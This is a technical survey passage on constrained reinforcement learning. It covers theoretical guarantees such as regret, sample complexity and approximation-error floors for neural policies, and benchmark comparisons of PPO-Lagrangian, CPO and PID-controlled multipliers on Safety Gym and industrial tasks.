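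Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, show that such limits can make learning easier as well as harder. They work backwards from the last step and call an action safe if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. The safe states and actions form a subgraph of the environment. For example, if the only actions with random outcomes are too costly, the subgraph has no random transitions.

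Their algorithm, SVAE, learns this subgraph and plans optimistically inside it. Its regret bound has two main parts. One grows with the variance of the total reward under safe policies, and the other measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An unsafe action is hard to recognise if it barely exceeds the limit or rarely leads to a dead end. When the total reward under safe policies is not random, the regret grows only polylogarithmically with K (as a power of ln K). A lower bound shows that both parts are unavoidable.

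SVAE doesn't need a known safe policy, so it has to break the limit while it learns. Its total excess over the limit is at most of order H√(NK), plus a term that depends on K only through logarithms. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, the total excess grows only polylogarithmically with K.

### What exact feasibility costs

So far the constraint has applied to the policies used during learning. A separate question is how much more data it takes to guarantee that the policy returned at the end has no violation at all. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answered it for an agent with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. To come within ε of the best reward, the agent needs, up to logarithmic factors,

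N / ((1−γ)³ ε²) samples if a violation of up to ε is acceptable, and

N / ((1−γ)⁵ ε² ξ²) samples if no violation is acceptable.

The first number is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The second has a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of 1/((1−γ)²ξ²). At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 when the slack ξ is 10 and 10,000 when ξ is 1.

To get an exactly feasible policy, the agent solves the problem with a slightly tighter limit, b − Δ, so that errors in the estimated cost do not push the policy's true cost above b. Tightening the limit reduces the reward by about λ*Δ, where the optimal multiplier λ* can be as large as 1/((1−γ)ξ). To keep this loss below ε, the agent has to choose Δ of order ε(1−γ)ξ and estimate the cost to within Δ instead of ε. Substituting this Δ for ε in the first formula gives the second. With γ = 0.99, ξ = 1 and ε = 1, the estimate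 has to be about a hundred times more accurate, which takes 10,000 times as many samples.

A small change to the two-action problem shows why slack matters so much. Suppose the safe action costs 0.24 and the risky one 0.26, with rewards of 0 and 1 as before and a limit of 0.25. The largest slack is then 0.01, and λ* is 50. The best policy takes the risky action half the time and earns 0.5. If the agent tightens the limit by 0.005 to allow for estimation error, it can take the risky action only a quarter of the time and loses half its reward.

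If a violation of ε is acceptable, the agent can loosen the limit slightly instead. This creates slack of order ε even when the original problem has almost none, which is why ξ does not appear in the first formula.

Bai and colleagues had reached zero violation by tightening the limit before Vaswani and colleagues did. On a common scale, Bai and colleagues' sample bound grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶, compared with 1/(1−γ)⁵ for Vaswani and colleagues. At γ = 0.99, this factor is a hundred times larger. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also reaches exact feasibility by tightening the limit, and its sample bound again contains 1/ξ².

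A simulator is a strong assumption, because a robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state to try an action there. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) removed this assumption for fixed-length episodes. Their agent learns by acting, and needs on the order of NH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and NH⁵/(ε²ξ²) if they are not. The second bound is larger by a factor of H²/ξ², which corresponds to the factor separating the two cases with a simulator.

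In both papers, exact feasibility applies to the returned mixture policy, not to the individual policies in it. Liu and colleagues bound the violation during learning only in the weak sense.

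## What happens to the proofs when policies are neural networks

A neural network has no separate parameter for each state, so changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in others. Theorems for such policies therefore add an approximation error, ε_bias, to the tabular convergence rates. Many require this error to be very small. The theorems that explicitly cover neural networks require each network's weights to stay so close to their random initial values that the network behaves like a linear model.

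### Four sources of error

The log-linear version of RPG-PD, the regularised primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues, shows where the errors come in. At each update, the agent fits the action values of the regularised Lagrangian with a weighted sum of features and moves the policy in the fitted direction. With n actions, step size η and regularisation weight τ, the theorem bounds the expected distance from the regularised solution after t updates by

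e^(−ητt) × initial distance + (η/τ) × constant + (2/τ) (√(n ε_bias) + √(n χ ε_stat)).

The first two terms are the optimisation error. More updates shrink the first and smaller steps shrink the second. The estimation error, ε_stat, is how much worse the fitted weights are than the best possible ones. It falls like 1/√K or 1/K, where K is the number of stochastic gradient descent steps used to fit the weights.

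The approximation error, ε_bias, is the squared error that remains even with the best weights. More training does not reduce it, though better features would. The factor χ measures distribution mismatch. It is large when the agent's data barely vary in some feature that matters in the states the optimal policy π* visits. Collecting more data of the same kind does not change it.

Mismatch also affects ε_bias, because the agent fits the weights in the states it visits, while ε_bias is their error in the states π* visits. Suppose the only feature is 1 for running and 0 for walking. On dry floors, where the agent has spent all its time, running is worth 1, so a weight of 1 fits perfectly. If π* also crosses ice, where running is worth −1, the squared error for running there is 4. The agent's data show no error, and nobody can measure the error on π*'s route without knowing π*.

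Lu and colleagues (October 2026) remove this dependence on π* by fitting the action values at a fixed, well-chosen set of state-action pairs. With d features, at most d(d+1)/2 pairs are enough to keep the error everywhere within (1+√d) ε_bias, plus a term for imperfect fitting. For 60 features, that means at most 1,830 pairs and a factor of 8.7. But the agent has to estimate action values at pairs it might never reach on its own, which may require a simulator. The pairs also depend on the features, and a neural network changes its features as it learns.

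### A violation that training cannot remove

Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and chooses left or right. Left costs 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and right costs 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The limit on expected cost is 0.25, which the agent could meet by choosing the zero-cost action in each room. But if the agent's features are the same in both rooms, it has to use the same action probabilities in both, and its expected cost is always 0.5. The best cost estimate it can fit with those features is 0.5 for both actions, so the cost provides no gradient for changing the policy. The policy can converge while its expected cost stays 0.25 above the limit.

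A convergence theorem can hold in such a case because its bound includes the approximation error. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, bound the final policy's expected optimality gap and violation by a constant times

ε + ε_bias^(1/6).

More samples can make ε small, but they don't reduce the second term, which sets a floor. If we ignore the constant, an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶ gives a floor of 0.1, and lowering the floor to 0.01 requires an ε_bias of 10⁻¹².

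The exponent 1/6 comes from a trade-off in the regularisation weight τ. As in Ding and colleagues' bound, the approximation error adds about √ε_bias/τ to the distance from the regularised solution. The gap and violation grow like the square root of that distance, so they contain a term of order ε_bias^(1/4)/√τ. Regularisation also adds a bias of order τ. These two terms are equal at τ = ε_bias^(1/6), and a smaller τ would increase the approximation term by more than it reduced the bias.

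This choice of τ can itself cause a lasting violation, because the penalty on large multipliers makes the final cost exceed the limit by τλ. In the two-action problem with a limit of 0.25 and τ = 0.1, the policy ends up choosing the risky action about 36% of the time.

The theorem requires fewer samples when ε is below the floor, but its error bound is then larger than ε. The sample complexity is of order 1/ε⁴ when ε_bias is zero, but only 1/ε² when ε_bias is positive and ε is below the floor. With ε = 0.01 and ε_bias = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm needs 10⁶ samples instead of 10⁸, again ignoring constants. It needs fewer because it stops reducing τ at 0.1, which makes the bound on the total error 0.11 instead of 0.01.

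Mondal and Aggarwal point out that tightening the limit in advance can remove the violation. This works only if some policy in the class can meet the tighter limit, and no policy in the class can do so in the two-room example. Their Slater condition does not rule the example out, because it allows the strictly feasible policy to lie outside the class.

### How small the approximation error has to be

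In other theorems for the final policy, the floor appears as a condition that ε_bias be below some power of the target accuracy ε. The table omits constants.

| Result | Required ε_bias | At ε = 0.1 | What ε_bias measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Mean squared error of the action values in states π* visits |
| Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024 | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Mean squared error of the advantages in states the regularised optimum visits |
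| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | Loss from replacing the ideal updated policy with the nearest one in the class |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Largest error of the action values for any state and action |

The requirement on ε_bias loosens from order ε⁸ to order ε⁶ because of the choice of τ. The term √ε_bias/τ must be at most of order ε². Ding and colleagues set τ to order ε², so ε_bias must be at most of order ε⁸. Mondal and Aggarwal set τ to order ε, so ε_bias can be as large as order ε⁶.

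The October result uses an unsquared error, while the 2023 and 2024 results use squared ones, so its condition is less lenient than it looks. An ε_bias of 10⁻⁸ in Ding and colleagues' result corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴, which is the October limit. The October condition is stricter in one respect, because it applies to the worst state and action instead of an average. The October result's advantages are that its condition doesn't depend on which states π* visits and that it allows several constraints.

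The May condition is harder to interpret. The corollary gives the bound on the loss as 1/ε¹⁶, which would restrict nothing, while the October paper gives it as ε¹⁶. The loss is also a cross-entropy, which stays positive for a random policy even when the class can represent that policy exactly. In the two-action problem, reproducing the optimal policy perfectly gives a loss of 0.56. The condition makes sense if it refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Even then, at ε = 0.1 the bound is 10⁻¹⁶, so the action probabilities can be off by no more than about 10⁻⁸ on average.

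None of these conditions is realistic for a learned critic. At γ = 0.99 the action values for the reward alone can reach 100, so an error of 10⁻⁴ is one part in a million. A critic accurate to one percent of that range has errors of up to 1, which is 10,000 times too large. The missing constants could change these numbers considerably, but they often contain powers of 1/(1−γ) that make the conditions stricter.

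### Fisher non-degeneracy

The 2024 result also assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, the condition from earlier sections that moving the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the policy. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F(θ) must stay above some μ_F > 0 for every θ. The regression for the natural gradient then has a single solution, and the bias of the fitted gradient shrinks like exp(−μ_F H/(40G²)) after H steps, where G bounds the gradient of the log-probabilities. If μ_F is ten times smaller, the fit takes ten times as many steps to reach the same bias.

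Log-linear policies fail this condition. For them, F is the average covariance of the features over actions drawn from the policy. Multiplying all the parameters by a large number makes the policy choose its most probable action almost every time, which pushes the covariance towards zero. The October paper cites Ni and Kamgarpour for a formal proof.

Keeping the parameters within fixed bounds can restore the condition, but it also excludes policies close to the optimum, because an optimal policy under one constraint needs randomness in at most one state. An entropy bonus gives every action a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. If two actions differ in value by 1, the regularised optimum picks the worse one with odds of about e^(−1/τ), which is 1 to 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 1 to 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. μ_F can therefore shrink exponentially as the target accuracy improves and τ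 shrinks, but the stated rates treat it as a constant.

Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, also give F a zero eigenvalue, however random the policy is. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all of its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Moving the parameters in that direction has no effect on the policy, which is why F has a zero eigenvalue. Units with smooth activations lack this symmetry, but when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect either. The Fisher condition in theorems for "general parameterisation" rules out most networks that practitioners train, even though these theorems do not assume a particular formula for the policy.

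### Why very wide networks behave like linear models

A different type of proof starts from the network itself. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the switching method CRPO, use a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(s,a) = (1/√m) × sum over units of (±weight × ReLU(unit's weights · features of s and a)).

The outgoing weights stay fixed at random values. Training changes only the incoming weights and keeps them within a fixed distance of their random starting values.

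Suppose the network has m = 10,000 units, the radius is 1, and each unit's incoming weights form a vector of length about 1. A typical unit's weight vector can then move by only 1/√m, or 1% of its length. This changes the unit's contribution to the output by at most about 0.0001, but 10,000 such changes can add up to 1, so the network can learn a substantial function even though the typical unit moves very little.

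Because the units barely move, few of them switch between zero and positive output on any given input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights therefore stays close to its initial value, and

f(new weights) ≈ f(initial weights) + initial gradient · (new weights − initial weights).

In the neural tangent kernel regime, a wide network is approximately linear in its weights. Its gradient at initialization acts as a set of fixed random features, and training only learns how to weight them. Fitting a value function is then close to linear regression, so proofs for linear models carry over with an error that shrinks as the network's width m grows.

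### CRPO with neural networks

CRPO's neural theorem covers both the actor and the critics, which use the same type of network. With high probability, the optimality gap and the violation of the returned policy, averaged over the random choice among stored policies, are at most of order

1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. This is a global guarantee for a network policy, with no separate ε_bias. Its dependence on the width is extremely weak, because halving the second term takes 256 times as many units. At γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms, that term falls below 100, the largest possible total cost, only when m exceeds 10²⁴. Bringing it down to 1 would take 10⁴⁰ units.

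The number of updates, T, must also grow with the network width, m. A policy that CRPO stores may exceed the limit by up to the tolerance, and the first term of the theorem's tolerance is of order m/((1−γ)√T). The printed bound on the violation omits this factor of m. When the factor is included, T must grow faster than m² for the violation to become small.

Two of the theorem's assumptions restrict the problems it covers. The first requires the features of visited state-action pairs to be spread out, so that the probability of their lying within a distance x of any plane through the origin is at most proportional to x. This ensures that few inputs lie near the points where units switch on or off. Xu and colleagues expect most ergodic problems to satisfy this assumption, but it fails whenever a single state-action pair has positive probability, because some plane through the origin contains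 that pair's features. The theorem therefore excludes every problem with finitely many states and actions. The second assumption is that an infinitely wide network of the same linearised kind can represent the action values of every policy the agent might try.

The theorem does not cover the experiments in the same paper, which used narrower networks with a second hidden layer.

### Neural critics and long-run averages

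For long-run average rewards, researchers have instead combined a general actor with a critic that is easier to analyse. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average optimality gap and constraint violation shrink like 1/√T over T steps of experience, apart from approximation errors and logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate for general policies was 1/T^(1/5). The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features rather than a neural network.

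The 1/√T rate holds only if the mixing time is known, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. If it is unknown, the rate can still come arbitrarily close to 1/√T, but only for very long runs. For example, a rate of 1/T^0.4 requires T to be at least on the order of the mixing time to the power of 20, which is 10²⁰ for a mixing time of ten steps.

The method uses multilevel Monte Carlo, which gives estimates with the small bias of a long run while collecting far fewer steps on average. The agent draws a level j with probability 1/2^j and collects 2^j steps. Its estimate is a one-step estimate plus 2^j times the difference between the average over all 2^j steps and the average over the first half. The factor 2^j offsets the probability 1/2^j, so the shorter averages cancel in expectation, leaving the average over the longest allowed run. If the maximum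 is 1,024 steps, the agent collects about 10 steps per estimate on average. The estimates have the same bias as those from a full 1,024-step run, but they vary more.

*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, July 2026) extended the 1/√T rate to neural critics, for which the best earlier rate was 1/T^(1/4). The obstacle was the step that keeps the network near its starting point. With that step, the bound on the critic's squared bias shrinks only like 1/H after H training steps, so reaching the required bias would take about T training steps at each of about T policy updates.

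They solve this by also choosing the number of critic training steps at random. For T = 10,000, with the longest critic run set to T steps, the critic trains for about 300 steps per policy update on average, but has the bias of a run of more than 9,000. The method doesn't need to know the mixing time. With high probability over the random initial weights, the average gap and violation are at most of order

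1/√T + √ε_bias + √ε_app,

up to logarithmic factors, where ε_app is the squared error of the best linearised critic.

This floor is much lower than the one for the final policy because it scales with √ε_bias rather than ε_bias^(1/6). For an ε_bias of 10⁻⁶, those terms are 0.001 and 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two theorems define total reward and cost differently, but a guarantee for the final policy seems to depend much more on an accurate policy class.

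The critic can have many layers, but it needs smooth activations, and its width must grow in proportion to T. For T = 10,000, a width of 10,000 gives 100 million weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. The sample complexity counts only steps in the environment, not this computation.

The actor still has to satisfy Fisher non-degeneracy. Naskar and Aggarwal give the example of a tabular softmax policy in which one parameter per state is held fixed and all action and state probabilities are above some minimum. They also assume that some policy in the class is strictly feasible, which rules out cases like the two-room example.

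| Result | Actor | Critic | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CRPO, 2021 | One wide ReLU layer, near its starting point | Same as actor | Random stored policy |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | General, with an invertible Fisher matrix | Linear in fixed features | Average over policies |
| Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026 | General, with Fisher non-degeneracy | Wide, many smooth layers, near its starting point | Average over policies |

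None of these theorems covers the last policy of a primal-dual method whose actor and critic are both ordinary deep networks.

### How deep policy gradients behave in practice

In *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the quantities that appear in such proofs, using PPO and TRPO on unconstrained simulated robot tasks. With the usual number of samples, the gradient estimates were often only weakly correlated with the true gradient, even while the agents improved. The learned value networks fitted their training targets well but estimated the true values poorly.

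The value errors are more worrying than the noisy gradients. Random noise largely cancels over many small updates, so it is not necessarily a problem for the theory, but bias does not cancel. PPO usually relies on the value network to estimate what happens after the steps it has observed, so a systematic error in the network biases the gradient. In a constrained problem, a critic that underestimates cost pushes the policy towards violations. MICE-CPO, from the section on trust regions, tries to correct this underestimation.

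A small experiment in the May 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues suggests that guarantees predict performance poorly. They tested log-linear policies on a gridworld, using 60 features, which is fewer than the number of state-action pairs. Their augmented Lagrangian method reached the optimal policy reliably. The log-linear version of RPG-PD, which has a comparable guarantee, performed poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method.

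Deep networks also change their features during training. Moalla, Miele and colleagues found in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) that PPO's networks can gradually lose the variety of their internal features and their ability to fit new targets (loss of plasticity). In severe cases, the policy's performance collapsed even when the critic was still doing well. PPO's limit on the size of policy changes did not prevent this, and it became less effective as the features deteriorated.

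A linearised network's features stay almost as they were at the start, so it can neither lose them in this way nor learn better ones. Theorems with a fixed ε_bias allow the features to change, but the bound has to hold for the worst features the network ever has. If the features deteriorate late in training, a small approximation error measured early on is weak evidence that the final policy's violation is small.

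## How deep safe reinforcement learning performs in experiments

The case for deep primal-dual methods rests on experiments, because the theorems do not cover the final policy of an ordinary deep network. The standard example, PPO-Lagrangian, keeps the structure of a primal-dual method but changes nearly every detail that the proofs rely on.

### PPO-Lagrangian in code

In each round, PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the multiplier to their average cost, and then improves the policy on the same data. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from the documentation of an open-source code library, gives the multiplier update as

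λ ← max(λ + η (C(π) − b), 0).

This is NPG-PD's update without the upper limit on λ. The policy update then uses a combined advantage,

A(s,a) = (A_R(s,a) − λ A_C(s,a)) / (1 + λ),

where A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the policy's steps from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 10% and cost a weight of 90%.

PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Its objective stops improving once the probability of a sampled action has moved more than about 20% in the favourable direction. This clipping discourages large changes to the policy but doesn't prevent them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the constrained version of PPO needs only small changes to the code but can oscillate.

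The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, another library, sets a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same values. The table compares the study's version with NPG-PD's main theorem.

| | NPG-PD theorem | PPO-Lagrangian |
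|---|---|---|
| Policy | Separate parameter for each state and action | Network with two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Policy update | One exact natural-gradient step | Up to 40 passes over 20,000 steps of data, in minibatches of 64 |
| Advantages | Exact | Estimated with learned critics |
| Cost compared with the limit | Discounted | Undiscounted total per episode |
| Multiplier updates | Billions, for a guaranteed error of 1% | 500 in a run of ten million steps |
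| Policy covered or used | Average of all policies | Last policy, or the best one seen in training |

With η = 0.035, an episode cost of 50 would raise λ by 0.875 under the formula above. Implementations often instead pass the excess to Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A steady excess then raises λ by about 0.035 per round, whether the excess is 2 or 200. At that pace, λ takes about 29 rounds to reach 1, and in the meantime the agent mostly learns to earn reward.

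The policy and multiplier updates also use different costs. Suppose an action causes a collision 300 steps later. The collision adds 1 to the episode cost used to update the multiplier, but with γ = 0.99 it adds only about 0.05 to the discounted cost that the policy update is meant to reduce. A rising multiplier puts more weight on A_C but does not change how heavily A_C discounts later costs.

Sampling noise adds to the problem. A batch of 20,000 steps holds 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, their average over the batch has a standard error of 6.7, which is more than a quarter of the limit.

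### The benchmark tasks

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used test suite for these methods, in 2019. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes its tasks. A simulated robot moves around an open floor, earning a small reward for progress towards a goal and a large one for reaching it. Each time it reaches a goal, a new one appears, until 1,000 steps have passed. Randomly placed hazards are often in the way, and touching them incurs a cost. The robots range from a simple point to the 12-jointed Doggo.

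Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 and added tasks, including some with several agents. Its navigation tasks include Goal, Button (press a series of buttons), Push (move an object to a target) and Circle (run around a circle without leaving a permitted strip). The number after a task's name gives its difficulty level.

The usual cost limit of 25 is lenient. If each step in contact with a hazard has a cost of 1, an agent can spend 2.5% of its time touching hazards and still meet the limit. Stooke and colleagues set limits from 25 for the point robot to 200 for Doggo.

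### CPO against Lagrangian methods

In CPO's original experiments, CPO did better than a primal-dual method. But according to Stooke and colleagues, the comparison published with Safety Gym found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Two larger benchmarks suggest that the ranking depends on the constraint limit and the task.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built all its methods on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. The table shows their results for nine simulated robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards. Each number is an average over two random seeds at the end of training.

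| Robot | TRPO reward | TRPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost | CPO reward | CPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 25.9 | 3.2 |
| Swimmer | 31.5 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 4.3 | 26.6 | 9.2 |
| Ant | 59.4 | 8.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 60.2 | 8.1 |
| Walker | 56.7 | 9.8 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 51.9 | 8.0 |
| Humanoid | 11.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Hopper | 32.8 | 7.3 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 27.3 | 8.1 |
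| Three-joint arm | 19.9 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| Six-joint arm | 4.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Drone | 19.6 | 1.7 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 |

On average across the nine robots, TRPO-Lagrangian had 51% lower cost and 39% lower reward than unconstrained TRPO, while CPO had 19% lower cost and 7% lower reward than unconstrained TRPO. CPO's cost was no lower than TRPO's on Ant and Hopper, but on Humanoid CPO had lower cost and higher reward than TRPO-Lagrangian.

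The limit in these tests was 0, which partly explains the pattern. Cost cannot go below 0, so the Slater condition fails and the excess C(π) − b is never negative. The multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, and TRPO-Lagrangian applies an ever larger penalty, which lowers both cost and reward. No method reached zero cost. The results measure how far each method reduces cost, but not how well it stays within a limit that the agent can meet.

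*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms, including CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the switching method CRPO, on simulated industrial planning problems such as scheduling power stations or blending fuels. The limit was 25. The table gives the reward in ten test episodes, with the violation cost in brackets. Most rewards are negative because they count money spent.

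| Problem | CPO | CRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 7,303 (0) | 7,599 (0) | 7,198 (0) |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,284 (30) | −1,277 (26) | −1,273 (20) |
| Maintenance with random failures | −1,240 (8) | −1,244 (103) | −1,217 (21) |
| Power stations, no network | −236,553 (6) | −236,989 (9) | −218,334 (9) |
| Power stations, four-node network | −319,469 (0) | −313,897 (0) | −553,465 (4) |
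| Grid batteries | −95,198 (0) | −90,590 (0) | −90,266 (0) |
| Power grid expansion | −313 (0) | −298 (0) | −352 (0) |
| Blending | 0 (190) | 0 (200) | 0 (190) |
| Plant scheduling | −31 (71) | −33 (71) | −12 (71) |
| Plant scheduling with machine assignment | −37 (71) | −37 (71) | −11 (71) |
| Air separation | −7,295 (25,563) | −7,330 (17,706) | −7,338 (16,019) |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of the eleven problems, CPO on six and CRPO on five. On the simpler power-station problem, an exact solver found a minimum cost of 197,258. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 11% above this minimum and CPO's was 20% above it. On the version with a transmission network, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was instead 73% higher than CPO's.

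Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian was the strongest method overall, but they counted only eight of the problems. They left out the four-node network and the grid expansion, where TRPO-Lagrangian did worse than both CPO and CRPO. Their scoring can also favor unsafe policies. On the maintenance problem without random failures, two methods with a violation cost of 11,461 ranked best because they earned more reward. They acknowledge that rescaling the violations can hide large differences.

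In the more recent Safety-Gymnasium tests by Lu and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit on all three tasks, while CPO did so on only one. Together, these results give Lagrangian methods a modest advantage at staying within limits, but a user cannot tell from them which method will do better on a new task.

### Fixed and automatic multipliers

According to OmniSafe's documentation, a large starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and small ones can lead to constraint violations. Spoor and colleagues avoided this problem at first by keeping the multiplier λ fixed. They trained PPO agents with 25 values of λ on each of four tasks, using ten seeds and running each for ten million steps.

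Reward and cost depended strongly on the multiplier λ. The value at which the cost crossed the limit of 25 rose from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1, then dropped for Push1, described in the study as the hardest task, so a good multiplier for one task did not reliably indicate a good one for another. The rewards were not rescaled, which may account for part of the variation. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the optimal λ by ten, without changing the best policy.

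Runs that adjusted λ automatically matched the best fixed value on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned more reward on Button1 and Push1, although training on Push1 had not fully converged. This is surprising because the fixed runs already had the right multiplier. If both kinds of run end with a cost of 25 and the automatic one earns more reward, its policy also has a higher Lagrangian value at the fixed multiplier. The fixed run was trained to maximise that value, so it must have stopped short of the maximum.

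Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning. When the multiplier is updated automatically, the agent starts with almost no penalty, learns the task first, and then corrects its behaviour. A fixed penalty makes the agent cautious from the start, before it has learned what it can gain from moving around. The changing multiplier may therefore help exploration, which plays no part in the theorems for exact gradients.

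They also found that return was almost linear in cost across different cost limits. If the best attainable reward really is linear in the cost limit, then, as in the two-action problem, no fixed multiplier can single out a policy with a cost of 25.

### The multiplier as a controller

An automatic multiplier keeps oscillating. Stooke and colleagues treat this as a control engineering problem. The standard update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, so it reacts late and keeps correcting after the error has gone.

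They replaced it with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. With Δ = C(π) − b for the current excess, the update is

I ← max(I + Δ, 0)

λ ← max(K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D [C(π) − previous cost]₊, 0).

The proportional term, with strength K_P, raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below the limit. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to rising costs even when they are still within the limit. For example, if the cost rises from 15 to 20 under a limit of 25, this term adds 5K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard update.

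The two-action problem shows why the proportional term helps. NPG-PD's policies circle the solution there because the quantity H stays constant. Let the multiplier be λ = I + K_P (p − 0.25), with I′ = p − 0.25, and write H with I in place of λ. As long as λ stays positive,

H′ = −K_P (p − 0.25)².

H therefore falls whenever the cost differs from the limit, and the loop becomes an inward spiral. With K_P = 1, each turn near the solution removes about three quarters of the remaining distance. The proportional term vanishes when the cost equals the limit, so it does not bias the solution, whereas an entropy bonus or a penalty on the multiplier does.

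PID control is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method, which penalizes the squared violation. Stooke and colleagues suggest that their version avoids a complication in the penalty method's dynamics. In continuous time, however, the two methods produce the same motion if K_P equals the penalty weight κ, because the penalty's gradient, κ(C − b)∇C, is then the same as what the proportional term adds. They differ in practice because PID control keeps λ fixed during many gradient steps on one batch.

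The theoretical support is limited. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 result by Platt and Barr, who showed that a continuous-time system converges if the Lagrangian has enough curvature. In the two-action problem this curvature is zero at λ = 1, and the standard method circles. Stooke and colleagues add damping with a proportional term but leave a rigorous analysis to future work. Their argument does not cover sampled costs, clipped updates or a derivative term that responds only to rising costs.

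In their experiments, they used the multiplier to control PPO agents on four Safety Gym tasks and measured the total excess over all training rounds, which is the strong violation defined earlier. Proportional control reduced this violation on every task for integral strengths K_I below 0.1. A high K_I also removed the oscillations without a proportional term, but it earned less reward because noise in the measured cost made the multiplier swing between extremes. On a Doggo task with a limit of 200, the derivative term eliminated the overshoot. The results are averages of about four runs per setting.

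Spoor and colleagues found less benefit when they compared the standard gradient update with a PI controller (K_D = 0) over six seeds. The table gives the share of training steps with violations after the agent first reached the limit, and the best return achieved within the limit.

| Task | Violations, gradient | Violations, PI | Best return, gradient | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
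| Goal1 | 47.3% | limit not reached | 18.76 | – |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The multiplier moved more smoothly with PI control on all four tasks, but violations fell on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the controller needs careful tuning. They tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, which is very weak. An excess of 25 raises λ by only 0.0025 per round through the integral term, so λ needs about 400 such rounds to reach 1. This may be why the agent never met the limit on Goal1. The proportional term adds no more than the integral term gains in one round. Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 0.25 and K_P = 1, which is hundreds of times stronger even after allowing for a tenfold difference in cost scaling. The experiment shows that PI control can fail with poor settings, but it is weak evidence about how well proportional control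 damps oscillations.

*LOCU* (2026) supports the point about tuning. It reports tests of a PID controller on a task with several constraints, using settings similar to those in the original PID paper. Only a narrow range of K_I, around 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady at their limits. Each constraint's multiplier affects the shared policy, and through it the other costs.

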